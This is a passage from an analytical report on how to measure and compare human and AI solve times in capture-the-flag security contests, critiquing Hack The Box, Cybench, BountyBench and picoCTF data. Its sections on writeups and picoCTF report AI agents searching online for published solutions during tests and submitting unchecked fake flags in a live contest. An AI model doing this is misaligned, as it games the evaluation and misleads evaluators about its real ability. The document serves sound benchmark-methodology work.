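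Agents also change the effective size of the pool. The winning team at BSidesSF ran several different models on each challenge in parallel and used the first flag returned. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) finds that when search algorithms are run this way, the winning time moves towards zero and varies less. N can therefore rise without new teams entering if someone pays for more agents. Macaulay and colleagues report that one team spent about $8,000 on model credits at a European contest in October 2025. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, an appeal from the security firm OtterSec, complains that leaderboards increasingly reflect token budgets rather than skill. Copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, so doubling them should help less than doubling the number of people. Mixing models is a sensible way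 to make the attempts more independent.

Some of the strongest human players are leaving CTFs. *The CTF scene is dead* reports that TheHackersCrew and other leading teams now play with fewer members or not at all. A challenge designer whom Macaulay and colleagues interviewed said that senior players had told organisers they wouldn't compete unless AI was banned. If enough strong players leave, first-blood times could rise on tasks that agents can't yet solve, even while agents improve.

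Others think the decline is overstated. Haris Pylarinos, Hack The Box's chief executive, told Help Net Security that AI was making human judgment and hands-on skill more important. His company found agent accounts in 17 of the top 25 teams at its 2026 business contest, so strong players were among those using agents. At NeuroGrid, the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box has an interest in this conclusion because it sells training for people, and NeuroGrid took place before the stronger models of 2026. But Include Security, which described agents taking over BSidesSF, also reports that agents couldn't solve most challenges on their own at harder contests such as DEF CON. It says professional security testing still needs experienced people, because the systems are much larger and there is no flag to confirm that a finding is real.

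*The CTF scene is dead* accepts that AI still struggles in the hardest finals, but considers this a poor defence of the format because very few people reach them and the qualifiers are easier. First-blood times on the hardest tasks may still mostly reflect human work, but there are few such tasks and the pools of competitors are tiny. These tasks are also becoming rarer. According to Macaulay and colleagues, language models solved all but one of the challenges in the DiceCTF 2026 qualifiers that involved taking control of compiled programs, a category that has long been among the hardest for AI.

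### Correcting for the pool

The easiest remedy is for organisers to publish how many entrants were active, ideally for each challenge. Registrations are a poor substitute because the active share varies. It was 39% at AI vs. Humans and 49% at Cyber Apocalypse. With two pool sizes and an estimate of k, an analyst can use N^(−1/k) to predict how much the extra entrants would reduce the fastest solve time. The prediction depends on how accurate the estimate of k is, and teams would also have to disclose how many agents they ran.

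Reporting the tenth solve instead of the first makes the figure less sensitive to one lucky or exceptionally gifted team, but does little to correct for growth in the pool. In the earlier example with k = 1 and a median time of 10 hours, the tenth of 100 solvers finishes after about 91 minutes and the tenth of 200 after about 44, so the time still roughly halves. A fixed quantile works better. The time by which 10% of active entrants have solved the challenge is about 91 minutes in both cases, because the tenth solver of 100 corresponds to the twentieth of 200.

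Quantiles have problems too. An influx of beginners makes the 10% time longer even if nobody has become slower, and there is no 10% time if fewer than 10% of entrants solve the challenge. Quantiles also don't remove AI from the data. At BSidesSF 2026, even the tenth solve of a challenge could easily have been an agent's.

Separate tracks address the AI problem directly if people join the human track and follow its rules. UMassCTF's *"Old Fashioned" Division* (2026) offered the same challenges as the main contest but prohibited autonomous agents. It relied on an honour system and gave no prizes, because the organisers feared prizes would tempt people to cheat. But Macaulay and colleagues warn that human-only boards without prizes draw few teams, as happened at KalmarCTF. UMassCTF's division also allowed chatbots for questions, scripts and debugging, so its solve times would still not be purely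 human.

A small human track also tends to have a slower first blood because fewer teams compete in it. If 1,000 teams enter the open track and 50 enter the human track, the open track's first blood will be about 20 times faster at k = 1, even if both groups work in the same way. Comparisons between the tracks should therefore use medians or other quantiles, as Hack The Box did at NeuroGrid.

Bans on AI are hard to enforce online. *To Play or Not to Play* (2026), by members of a university team with 20 years of CTF experience, concludes that organisers can't ban AI effectively. RitzSec, an online contest that allowed limited AI, tried harder than most and banned around 100 teams after it closed. Its organisers checked written solutions, interviewed top teams and looked for invented flags, which models submit far more often than people do. They used solve times only to decide whom to investigate,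 which matters for measurement because deleting every suspiciously fast solve would also delete the best human times.

Organisers can supervise competitors much more closely in person. At the UK Cyber Team's final, competitors used locked-down laptops that blocked copying and pasting. One still reached an AI feature through a search tool, but the organisers caught it by inspecting network traffic. For online events, Debono proposes a contest in which players share their screens and the fastest to solve a challenge without AI wins.

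The cleanest human times would come from recruited experts who work alone, under observation, on one task at a time. The evaluator would know their experience, control their tools and see when they started, and the average time would not fall just because a platform became popular. But experts cost money, may not try as hard as competitors do, and will sometimes give up, which gives only a lower limit on the time they would have needed. With three or four people per task, one lucky guess can change the average considerably. It would be cheaper to time experts on a sample of contest tasks and use the ratio between their times and the scoreboard's to adjust the rest. The evaluator would need to check the ratio separately for easy and hard tasks, and again whenever the contest's entrants or their tools changed.

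## Hints, guided steps and published solutions

A competitor usually has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and a hint can remove most of the search. If finding the flaw takes 50 minutes and exploiting it takes 10, a competitor who knows where to look could finish in 10 minutes instead of 60. These times describe different tasks, so comparing an AI agent's result with an unaided human time is misleading if the agent received help or had already seen a published solution.

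### Hints during a contest

CTFd, software for running contests, lets organisers give hints away or sell them for points. In the example in CTFd's *Free or paid hints that users can unlock*, a user with 300 points buys a 50-point hint and drops to 250. Users need enough points to buy a hint, so nobody can buy one at the start, when every score is zero. CTFd suggests adding a very easy challenge that gives everyone some points to spend.

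Under these rules, most teams that get first blood do so without trading points for hints. A team that solves a challenge in the first 20 minutes has had little time to earn points, and a team near the top of the scoreboard has more to lose by giving them up. The median time also includes teams that traded points for a hint after being stuck for hours.

A free hint released to everyone during the contest also tends to affect the median time more than first blood. Suppose the organisers publish a hint after four hours that halves each team's remaining work. If the fastest team needs one hour and the median team needs ten, first blood stays at one hour while the median falls to seven. But if even the fastest team would have needed twelve hours, the hint brings first blood down to eight. Organisers have the most reason to publish a hint when nobody has solved a challenge, so the longest first-blood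 times are the most likely to reflect a hint. An evaluator using a long first-blood time should check the contest's announcements for hints.

Comparing people who used hints with people who didn't is a misleading way to measure the effect of hints, because people who are struggling ask for them. In a hypothetical group of 100 players, 60 solve a challenge in 30 minutes without a hint. The other 40 would need three hours without one, but each takes a hint after one hour, which halves the remaining work, and finishes after two hours in total. The hint users took four times as long as everyone else, although the hint saved each of them an hour.

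Hints can even raise the median solve time, as AI help probably did at NeuroGrid, because more slow players finish. Evaluators could avoid both problems by giving the hint to a random half of the players and counting those who never finish as well as those who do.

### Guided Mode on Hack The Box

Hack The Box offers a more structured kind of help on machines it has retired from competition. Its *Guided Mode for Machines* describes a series of questions in which each correct answer unlocks the next, until the player has both the user and root flags. Players can open hints beside the questions, and many machines also have an official walkthrough.

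Hack The Box introduced Guided Mode in July 2023 for more than 80 Easy machines. The company's *Accelerate your cybersecurity learning with a new "Guided Mode" feature* (2023) explains that the mode was limited to retired machines, where players earn no points, because it makes machines easier to solve. Its *Powerful new perks for VIP/VIP+ members* (2024) announced the mode for Medium machines too.

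Guided Mode therefore can't directly shorten a first-blood time, since first blood is taken long before a machine retires. But competitors may get faster by practising on guided machines and reading writeups (published solutions), which is one possible explanation for the fall in Hack The Box's first-blood times.

Times on retired machines are harder to interpret. Players can switch between Guided Mode and the ordinary mode, and Hack The Box counts a flag from either mode as completing that part of the machine. A list of completion times could mix people who worked alone with people guided by a dozen leading questions. An evaluator who wants human times for these machines needs to know which mode each player used and whether they opened the walkthrough.

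### Cybench with step-by-step questions

Cybench's guided condition resembles Guided Mode, except that the solver is a language model. For each task, Zhang and colleagues wrote a sequence of questions, called subtasks, that always ends by asking for the flag. MOTP, the task with the faulty check of one-time codes, has five. The second asks which file contains the flaw, and GPT-4o got it wrong. The third names that file, so the model could continue despite its mistake. It answered the remaining questions correctly and found the flag.

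GPT-4o solved seven of 40 tasks (17.5%) with the questions and five (12.5%) without them, and the first solve time of its hardest solved task rose from 11 minutes to 52. The increase in minutes looks far more impressive than the two extra tasks, but it depends on one task, MOTP, whose first solve time could be wrong by four hours.

Other models gained less or did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%, a loss of one task. Llama 3.1 405B doubled its score from three tasks to six. Over all eight models, successes rose from 31 to 35 out of a possible 320. Four models improved, three declined and one stayed the same. These models date from 2024, and changes of one task could easily be chance. The questions may also have hurt some runs by pushing the model along the intended route when it would have found another.

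Answering the questions was also easier than solving the task. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best score on the questions, 46.8%, but found the flag in only 10% of tasks, whether or not it was given the questions.

The 52 minutes shouldn't count as the length of task GPT-4o could handle. The human team that set the time had to find the leaked password and the faulty check on its own, while GPT-4o had questions that showed it what to look for. A fair comparison would time people who had the same five questions, and they would probably need much less than 52 minutes.

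### Four levels of information in BountyBench

Cybench compares agents with and without help, while *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) varies the amount of help across four levels. It uses 40 real vulnerabilities from 25 open-source software projects, and each vulnerability had earned its finder a reward, or "bug bounty". At the lowest level, an agent receives the code and a running copy of the system and must find and exploit a flaw. At the second level, it also learns the type of weakness from a standard catalogue called CWE. At the third, it also receives the title of the original bug report, and at the fourth, the whole report.

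Each agent had up to three attempts at each vulnerability and stopped after its first success. The table shows the results for two agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and a custom agent that the research group built. The last column is the cost of the custom agent's tokens over all 40 vulnerabilities.

| Information given | Solved by Claude Code | Solved by custom agent | Cost of custom agent |
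|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | $203 |
| Weakness type | 3 | 4 | $180 |
| Type and report title | 10 | 7 | $169 |
| Full report | 23 | 27 | $63 |

Information clearly made the tasks easier, and most of the gain came with the full report. Cost is a rough proxy for agent time, since an agent that processes fewer tokens generally finishes sooner. Part of the fall in cost comes from fewer retries. With the full report, the custom agent made at least 66 attempts, a minimum that assumes all 27 of its successes came on the first attempt. Without information, it made at most 120. Its cost per attempt therefore fell by at least 40%, so the report also reduced the work per attempt.

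More information doesn't necessarily shorten a run. On one vulnerability in the program MLflow, the custom agent first followed the steps in the report, but they failed because its account could only view data. It then had to diagnose the error and change its plan. The agent also tested its exploit before submitting it in 20 of its 27 successful runs with the full report. Testing takes time, but it probably prevented some failures. An agent with no lead might have given up sooner, making its run shorter but less useful.

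A lead can also prompt an agent to look things up online. Claude Code looked up web pages three times, all at the level where it had the report's title. One title included the vulnerability's CVE identifier (its public catalogue number), so the agent fetched the official description and then succeeded. The other two look-ups were for a different vulnerability and found nothing useful.

The full report also came with a stricter test of success. In one task, users of the Lunary platform could delete other people's projects. Without the report, an agent could demonstrate the flaw on any suitable project, but with it the agent had to delete one particular project. Claude Code solved this task with only the title and failed with the full report. The same happened with two other vulnerabilities. These reversals could be chance, but the top level also differs from the level below in more than the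 amount of information given.

The four levels of information correspond roughly to different jobs. An outside researcher looking for a reward starts with no information, while an employee checking that researcher's claim starts with the full report. The time an agent takes to check a reported vulnerability is poor evidence of how quickly it could find one without the report.

### Writeups and training data

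A writeup is the most complete form of help because it explains how to get from the start of a challenge to the flag. Hack The Box gives subscribers official writeups for every retired machine, and in 2024 it announced them for retired challenges too. Other organisers publish theirs publicly. Zhang and colleagues thank Cybench's four sources for releasing detailed writeups, which help anyone building a benchmark but also reveal the answers. Their announcement of Cybench includes the answers to all five MOTP questions, one of which is the flag.

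An agent with internet access can search for published solutions during a test. Peters, who ran models on Cybench and two other collections of CTF tasks, caught them searching for writeups several times before he restricted their network access. If an agent finds one, its recorded time includes finding and reading the solution but leaves out most of the work that the human time represents. Cutting off the internet solves this, but the evaluator has to separately allow connections to the practice servers that some challenges need.

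Solutions that a model has already seen in training are harder to deal with. Peters considers it nearly certain that training data included many of his tasks. He cites analyses in which contamination raised scores by up to about 14 percentage points on some tests and made no difference on others. Contamination is a particular problem for solve times because a single memorized solution to a five-hour challenge can make a model appear capable of five-hour tasks.

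Nearly all the Cybench tasks that models solved in 2024 were newer than those models' training data, which reduces the risk that the models had seen published solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, so its lead in the unguided condition is less certain than the other results. Newer models are trained on later data that may include the solutions, so a score on the same 40 tasks in 2026 is less trustworthy than one from 2024.

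BountyBench provides some evidence that partial memories don't help agents much. Zhang and colleagues found 192 runs in which an agent mentioned a CVE identifier while looking for a flaw. The identifier was correct in 49 of them, but only three of those 49 runs succeeded, and in all three the report's title had revealed the identifier. Remembering a CVE identifier is much less useful than remembering a writeup, so this is weak evidence about how much memory helps on CTF tasks with published solutions.

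Evaluators can test for memorisation by rewriting a challenge, for example by changing the flag, renaming the variables and rearranging the code, while leaving the flaw and the method of exploiting it intact. If an agent solves the original in two minutes and takes 40 on the rewritten version, it may have remembered the original, but the new code might also be harder to read. A good test would therefore apply the same changes to challenges published after the model's training, which it can't have memorised, and compare the two slowdowns. An equal slowdown still wouldn't prove that the model had never seen a solution, because a model that learned the underlying trick from a writeup could also apply it to the rewritten version.

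### Signs of leaks in picoCTF's solve times

Solve times can also help detect leaks among human teams. The 2020 picoCTF *Competition Rules* prohibit sharing flags or overly revealing hints with other participants and asking people online for help, but they allow tools from the internet. An AI agent is hard to classify under these rules because it is an internet tool that can do what an outside helper would.

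Weaker teams usually produce a late burst of solves after a leak, but this did not happen at picoCTF in 2026. Kearns and colleagues found that the fast solves began as soon as the contest opened, and that the mean first solve time on hard challenges had fallen from 309 minutes in 2021 to 29. Every team ranked from sixth to fiftieth solved every hard challenge, whereas teams in those places had solved between 71% and 92% in previous years.

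This is good evidence that no solution spread from team to team during the contest. It is weaker evidence against a leak before the contest opened, because that would also produce immediate solves by strong teams. But such a leak would have had to cover most of the hard challenges, and Kearns and colleagues say the challenges were new, so AI assistance remains the more likely explanation.

Some participants also told the organisers that their agents had found fake flags in outside repositories and submitted them without checking. Kearns and colleagues treat these reports as preliminary, and only a small number of people made them, but they show agents looking for published answers during a live contest. The search failed visibly because real solutions to the new challenges weren't yet available. On an old benchmark task, the same search could have found the real flag, and the log would have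 recorded a very fast solve.

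## Falling solve times on Hack The Box, 2017 to 2026

First solve times on Hack The Box have fallen more gradually and over a longer period than those on hard picoCTF challenges, which dropped suddenly in 2026. The main evidence is *The Death of the CTF*, a white paper by Jacob Krell, who works in offensive security and AI development. Suzu Labs, a cybersecurity and AI firm, published the paper, and Security Boulevard syndicated it in March 2026. Krell concludes that AI is the best explanation for the fall. His data leave little doubt that times fell, but they are much weaker evidence of the cause.

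### Where the times come from

Krell collected user-blood and root-blood times for 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025: 124 Easy, 143 Medium, 98 Hard and 58 Insane. He left out machines with missing or inconsistent timestamps. If Hack The Box released one machine a week, about 450 came out in that period, and his collection is nearly complete.

All the times come from the writeups that 0xdf publishes on a personal website. For example, *HTB WhiteRabbit* (0xdf, 2025) covers a machine rated Insane, on which the player ar0x took user blood after 1 hour 9 minutes 36 seconds and the player Ap4sh took root blood after 1 hour 48 minutes 56 seconds.

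Hack The Box's *0xdf Blog Posts* identifies 0xdf as David Forsythe. In *About Me*, 0xdf describes working for the company since January 2021, partly on reviewing and testing machines before release. The archive is therefore not independent of the platform, though there is no obvious motive for changing the times, and winners would probably notice. The archive also lags behind the races. For example, WhiteRabbit came out in April 2025, but its writeup appeared when the machine retired that December.

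To look for an effect of AI, Krell split the machines at the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, leaving 286 before it and 137 after. He had first tried three eras, with a separate one for AI agents, but only 17 Hard and five Insane machines fell into the agent era. Merging the last two eras gave him larger samples but grouped machines from ChatGPT's first weeks with machines from late 2025, when agents were far more capable.

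### How far the times fell

Krell fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the solve time against the release date. Root-blood times fell by 16.5% a year, halving roughly every 3.8 years, and user-blood times fell by 16.0% a year. So strong a trend would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ for root blood).

Release date is still a weak predictor of any single machine's solve time. It accounts for 12% of the variation in log root times (R² = 0.12) and 9% for user times. Difficulty presumably accounts for much of the rest, because the trend line is fitted to Easy and Insane machines together. Krell gives no margin of error for the annual rate of 16.5%, but his R² and sample size imply a 95% interval of about 12% to 20%.

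Pooling the tiers is also a problem because the share of Insane machines fell from 15% in the earlier era to 11% in the later one. If every tier had kept its earlier median, this change alone would have lowered the typical root time by about 10%, about a seventh of the decline that Krell's line implies. This is a rough calculation from his figures, not one he makes. The change in mix can't explain the whole decline, since he reports a downward slope in all four tiers, but he doesn't publish the slopes.

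He does publish the medians for each tier:

| Race | Tier | Before Nov 2022 (minutes) | After (minutes) | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root blood | Easy | 54.8 | 28.9 | −47% | 0.0001 |
| Root blood | Medium | 106.0 | 72.5 | −32% | 0.0011 |
| Root blood | Hard | 261.1 | 191.1 | −27% | 0.0279 |
| Root blood | Insane | 926.6 | 302.5 | −67% | 0.0350 |
| User blood | Easy | 21.5 | 12.7 | −41% | 0.0018 |
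| User blood | Medium | 56.0 | 40.3 | −28% | 0.0050 |
| User blood | Hard | 107.1 | 110.9 | +4% | 0.19 |
| User blood | Insane | 271.5 | 211.9 | −22% | 0.22 |

The p-values come from a test of whether times in the later era tend to rank below those in the earlier one. Krell calls all four root-blood results significant because each p-value is below 0.05. But running four tests raises the probability that at least one p-value will be that low by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for this, divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0125. The results for Easy and Medium machines remain significant at that threshold, but those for Hard and Insane machines do not.

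Krell's tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only a decrease. This is defensible because he had expected one, but two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values and put Hard and Insane above even the original 0.05 threshold. The later era has only 15 Insane machines, so the 67% fall, the paper's most dramatic result, is one of its least certain.

For user blood, Krell found no significant change on Hard or Insane machines. The median barely changed on Hard machines, and there were so few Insane machines that the test could easily have failed to detect a real fall of 22%.

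### Windows and Linux

The set contains 288 Linux and 121 Windows machines. The clearest result is for Medium Windows machines, whose median solve time fell 61%, from 118.6 minutes to 45.9 (p = 0.0003). The median for Medium Linux machines fell only 12%, so most of the improvement in that tier seems to have come from Windows.

Krell's figures don't support his claim that Windows solve times fell more steeply than Linux times at nearly every tier. Windows times appear to have fallen less at two of the four tiers, Easy and Insane. On Easy machines, Linux times fell by 36% and Windows times by 22%. On Insane machines, Linux times fell by 77% and times for the whole tier by 67%, which suggests that Windows times fell less. Windows times probably did fall further on Hard machines, where Linux times fell by 11% and times for the whole tier by 27%.

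The median solve time for the whole Easy tier fell by 47%, more than for either Linux or Windows machines separately. A change in the mix of operating systems can cause this, so it may account for some of the drop. Krell doesn't say whether the operating-system figures refer to user or root blood, but the size of the Medium times suggests root.

### Two races on one machine

User blood and root blood are separate races, so the gap between them doesn't measure how long any one player took to get from foothold to full control. On WhiteRabbit the gap is 39 minutes 20 seconds. Ap4sh would have taken about 19 minutes to get from foothold to full control after gaining the foothold at 90 minutes, or nearly 39 minutes after gaining it just behind ar0x. The archive doesn't show which case occurred.

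Krell points this out but still uses the difference to estimate how long the second stage takes, which he calls privilege escalation. The median estimate fell by 27% on Easy machines, 35% on Medium, 41% on Hard and 39% on Insane. He concludes that privilege escalation sped up more than the foothold did. The medians for Medium, Hard and Insane machines fit this conclusion, though the difference on Medium is small. On Easy machines, the median foothold time fell more, by 41%. Krell gives no significance tests for the second stage.

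For this analysis Krell excluded 37 machines on which the first root blood came no later than the first user blood. He attributes these cases to players who skipped the foothold or found a direct route to root. Excluding them is reasonable, because subtracting the two times makes no sense for such machines, but it removed a larger share of the earlier ones. According to his sample sizes, he dropped 33 of the 286 earlier machines (12%) and four of the 137 later ones (3%), all four rated Insane.

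The excluded machines have the smallest differences, at zero or below. Removing them raises the earlier median on Easy, Medium and Hard machines and leaves the later median unchanged, which makes the decline look larger. On Insane machines, the exclusion probably makes the decline look smaller, because it removed a larger share of the later machines. The direct routes may also have become rarer because Hack The Box tested machines more thoroughly before release. In that case, a comparison of the eras would also reflect differences in machine design.

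### A steady decline or a break in 2022

If solve times fall at a constant rate for eight years, the later years will have lower times than the earlier ones wherever an analyst splits them. A difference between the periods before and after November 2022 therefore isn't evidence that anything changed then. It is more useful to compare the observed difference with the one a steady decline would produce. Krell doesn't do this, but a rough comparison can be made from his figures.

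The middle of the earlier era is January 2020 and the middle of the later one is May 2024, about 4.3 years apart. At a steady 16.5% a year,

0.835^4.3 ≈ 0.46

so times should be about 54% lower in the later era. The actual root-blood falls were 47%, 32%, 27% and 67%. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, with each tier weighted by its number of machines, they come to about 42%. Part of the 54% reflects the changing mix of tiers, and without that part the prediction is about 49%. The eras therefore differ by slightly less than a steady decline predicts.

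A break would have the opposite effect. If times had stayed flat until November 2022, dropped at once and then stayed flat again, a straight line through the data would smooth out the drop and underestimate the difference between the eras. The drop would have to be about 69% to produce Krell's 16.5% slope. A decline that became steeper after 2022 would also make the eras differ by more than the line predicts. Only the Insane tier shows such a large difference.

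These calculations can't rule out a break. The line follows average logarithms while the table gives medians, and the true rate could be nearer 12% than 16.5%. The average could also hide a break on Insane machines. One possible reason for the small difference is that times fell fastest in Hack The Box's first years, when its membership was presumably small and growing quickly.

Krell's evidence for a break is mostly visual. He says that the trend lines on his scatter plot look steeper after 2022. The missing test is a regression that allows both the level and the slope to change:

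ln T = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − t₀)

Here T is the root-blood time, t is the release date, and t₀ is November 2022. D is 0 before that date and 1 after it, and a takes a different value for each difficulty tier. A negative c means times dropped suddenly at the break, and a negative d means they then fell faster than before. An analyst should repeat the test with other dates, because if a break in 2020 fits equally well, the data give no reason to single out the launch of ChatGPT. The archive is public, so anyone could run the test.

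Whether the decline accelerated also matters for Krell's forecasts. He expects that, at 16% a year, solve times on Easy and Medium machines will consist mostly of connection and start-up delays "within a few years". But at 16.5% a year from mid-2024, the Easy root median would take almost ten years to fall from 29 minutes to five, and the Medium median would take almost fifteen years to reach five minutes. Solve times would have to fall much faster than he measured for his prediction to hold, unless it refers only to footholds on Easy machines, which would reach five minutes in about five years.

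### Krell's case for AI

Krell considers three explanations other than AI for the falling solve times (more competitors, more writeups and better conventional tools) and finds that none matches the whole pattern. He thinks AI does, so he treats it as the likely main cause, but he accepts that the data can't prove causation.

He rejects growth in the number of competitors as an explanation because it should speed up all tiers about equally, whereas the observed effect "scales with difficulty". Neither claim holds. The fall in solve times shrinks from 47% on Easy machines to 27% on Hard ones, then rises to 67% on Insane ones, so the second claim depends on the 15 later Insane machines.

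Growth in the number of competitors also shouldn't affect all tiers equally. Extra competitors lower the first-blood time more when individual times vary widely (a small k), as the formula for the fastest of N solvers shows. A doubling of the pool between the eras would produce all four observed falls if k were about 1.1 for Easy machines, 1.8 for Medium, 2.2 for Hard and 0.6 for Insane. Nobody has measured k for these tiers, and there is no particular reason to expect those values, but the pattern Krell relies on doesn't rule out growth as the cause. The number of people able to solve an Insane machine may also have grown at a different rate from the number able to solve an Easy one.

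The growth in serious competitors needed to explain the whole trend isn't extreme. Their number would have to grow about 20% a year at k = 1, or 43% at k = 2, to produce a 16.5% yearly fall. Over the whole period, the pool would become about five times as large at k = 1 and 22 times as large at k = 2. (This arithmetic isn't Krell's either.) In its research brief *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, Hack The Box claims more than 4.3 million members, but that figure includes everyone who ever signed up. The relevant number is how many capable people start on a new machine within minutes of its release, and Krell has no data on it.

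Krell rejects writeups as an explanation for the faster times because they should mainly help players recognise a familiar flaw and gain a foothold, yet he finds that privilege escalation sped up more. On Easy machines, however, his figures show that the foothold stage sped up more. It is also unclear why writeups should help less with privilege escalation, since they cover both stages. Krell suggests that Windows times fell steeply because attacks on Windows networks are well documented and repeatable. He takes this as a reason AI would do well there, but people can read the same documentation.

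Krell accepts that conventional tools explain the gradual decline in solve times before 2022, but says they can't explain why the decline accelerated afterwards. The argument is sound if the decline did accelerate, but he hasn't shown that it did.

He adds that the other explanations partly depend on AI, because people use it to write tools and documentation. That is plausible for recent years, but he doesn't measure it. The claim also makes his hypothesis harder to test, since a fall in solve times caused by better writeups could then count as evidence of AI's effect.

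If AI shortened solve times, one might expect it to have helped most on Easy machines and least on Insane ones, because in 2024 unaided models solved only the quickest Cybench tasks. Times fell by 47% on Easy machines, 32% on Medium and 27% on Hard, which fits this pattern well, but the Insane result doesn't. Krell emphasizes the Insane result even though the other three tiers fit the AI explanation better. But AI could also save hours on a long machine without solving it alone. Krell suggests that players use an agent for the tedious search through a system after the foothold, which would explain why root times on Hard machines fell while user times didn't.

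Other changes happened around the time of ChatGPT's launch. 0xdf's list of publications includes a February 2023 Hack The Box post introducing Seasons, a new competition format. If Seasons encouraged more players to race on release day, first-blood times would have fallen from early 2023 even without AI. Krell doesn't discuss this possibility. Several modest causes could also have produced the trend together, and showing that none of them fully explains it doesn't rule that out.

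Krell has some direct evidence for his view. He has competed on Hack The Box at every difficulty level and says that winning first bloods at the top increasingly requires AI. This is one person's account and doesn't show how much time AI saves, but it agrees with the reports from BSidesSF and DiceCTF.

Better evidence would have to come from the platform. Hack The Box receives mainly a flag and a timestamp, so it has less to check for AI use than a chess site, which can examine every move for signs of computer help. Krell therefore proposes a voluntary "Solved with AI" box that players could tick when they submit a flag. Some would lie to protect an advantage, but even a rough count would let analysts check whether solve times fell most where players used AI most.

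Suzu Labs has a commercial interest in the paper's message. It sells continuous simulated attacks with a human "Hacker in the Loop", according to SecurityBuzz's *Suzu Labs Acquires Emulated Criminals*. Krell writes that the hacker in the loop remains the decisive factor, and he recommends that companies move from periodic security tests to continuous work. This is a reason to be more careful with his interpretation, but it doesn't affect the recorded times, which others can check.

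### Hack The Box's annual business contest

Krell's data stop in October 2025. Hack The Box's own figures run into 2026, but they describe a different event and a different kind of time. Every year the company holds a contest for corporate security teams, which it called Business CTF in 2024 and has since called the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. Hack The Box reports these results:

| Year | Median time of a solve, from the start of the event | Teams that solved everything |
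|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26.1 hours | 2 |
| 2025 | 16.3 hours | 3 |
| 2026 | 13.8 hours | 15 |

The median solve time fell by 47% in two years. It covers all recorded solves, so it depends much less on a few exceptional players than a first-blood time does. But it is counted from the start of the contest, so it includes hours spent on other challenges.

The median can also fall without anyone getting faster. Suppose teams submit 1,000 flags at an even rate over 50 hours, so the median is 25 hours. The next year, those teams repeat their results, but beginners join and submit another 500 flags, all for easy challenges, in the first ten hours. The median falls to 12.5 hours. Adding easy challenges could have a similar effect.

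Hack The Box acknowledges in its brief that the challenges, competitors, preparation and tools all changed, and that the figures don't mean people became 47% more skilled. Help Net Security likewise concludes that the data can't separate these causes. However, Hack The Box labels the challenge difficulty as comparable across the years on its chart, while noting on the same page that the mix changed. The brief doesn't include the data needed to settle this, such as solve times for each difficulty level.

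Recent AI agents do not easily explain the timing of the fall. About 80% of it came between 2024 and 2025, and only 20% between 2025 and 2026, when agents improved greatly. By contrast, nearly all the growth in the number of teams that solved every challenge came in 2026. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) reports that the set of challenges also grew over the period, which makes the 15 complete solutions more impressive, unless the added challenges were easy. Stronger AI could have helped teams finish the last hard challenges without much affecting the median, since most flags come from easier ones.

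In 2026 the company counted AI agents for the first time in this series, using accounts that teams had designated for them. There were 93 such accounts across 54 teams, but only 46 were active. Of the top 25 teams, 17 (68%) had an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75 (21%). ITPro quotes the company as saying that this doesn't establish that AI made the teams better. Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents.

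The brief nevertheless calls AI "a leading accelerator", relying on the NeuroGrid comparison. It also advises employers to keep training people and to pair their best staff with AI. The company has an interest in both recommendations, because it sells training for people and testing for AI agents.

The agent accounts can't have caused much of the fall directly, because they submitted only 4.2% of the flags. Even if all of those flags had arrived in the first half of the contest, removing them would move the median only from the time when 50% of all flags had arrived to the time when about 52% had. But the 4.2% excludes flags that people found with the help of a chatbot or an agent and submitted from an ordinary account.

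## Timing the AI agent itself

When an agent works without human help, its software can log every step, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess how much of the recorded time was human work. But the evaluator still has to decide what to count and how to treat failed attempts, and either decision can change which agent looks faster.

### Minutes, tokens, tool calls and money

An agent works in a loop. A language model reads the task and writes a command, the agent's software runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. Each command is a tool call. An evaluator can measure this loop in wall-clock minutes, tokens, tool calls or the price of the tokens.

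Minutes matter most to someone defending a computer, but even one solve can be timed in several ways. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) gives timings for a file-analysis challenge that CAI solved at a contest in October 2025. Twenty-six seconds after starting, the agent ran the search that revealed the flag. It then made further checks and finished its analysis at 4 minutes 42 seconds. A person submitted the flag, and the server logged it at 6 minutes 38 seconds, about 15 times the shortest time.

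An agent's completion time also depends on how fast the provider serves the model. In *Does the same coding model perform differently via subscription and API*, engineers at the software company Lansweeper gave the same agent and model the same coding task, changing only how they bought access and which speed tier they requested. Completion times changed, although the model was no better or worse at the work.

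Elapsed time also depends on how many copies of the agent run in parallel. If each challenge takes an agent 30 minutes, one copy needs five hours to finish ten challenges, while ten copies need half an hour. An evaluator should therefore report both the elapsed time and the total time across all copies.

Counting tokens avoids both problems, because the count doesn't depend on how fast the provider serves the tokens or which copy processes them. But a large model uses more computation per token than a small one, and a program that spends an hour guessing passwords uses hardly any tokens. Counting tool calls is even cruder, because one call might read a line of text and another might scan a whole network. Measuring the cost of a run puts models with different token prices on one scale, but prices change, so the same run could cost much less a year later.

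### Averaging only the successes

Suppose two agents each get one attempt at ten tasks, with a limit of 60 minutes per task. Agent A solves the two easiest, in 4 and 6 minutes, and works on each of the others until time runs out. Agent B solves the same two in 5 and 7 minutes, and six more in 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 50 minutes.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
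| Mean time of successful attempts | 5 min | 26.5 min |
| Mean time on the two tasks both solved | 5 min | 6 min |
| Share solved by 10 minutes | 20% | 20% |
| Share solved by 30 minutes | 20% | 50% |
| Share solved by 60 minutes | 20% | 80% |
| Total time, with failures, per task solved | 245 min | 41.5 min |

A seems five times as fast as B when we compare the mean times of their successful attempts, mostly because B also solved harder tasks, which take longer. If A improved and began solving those tasks too, its mean time would get worse.

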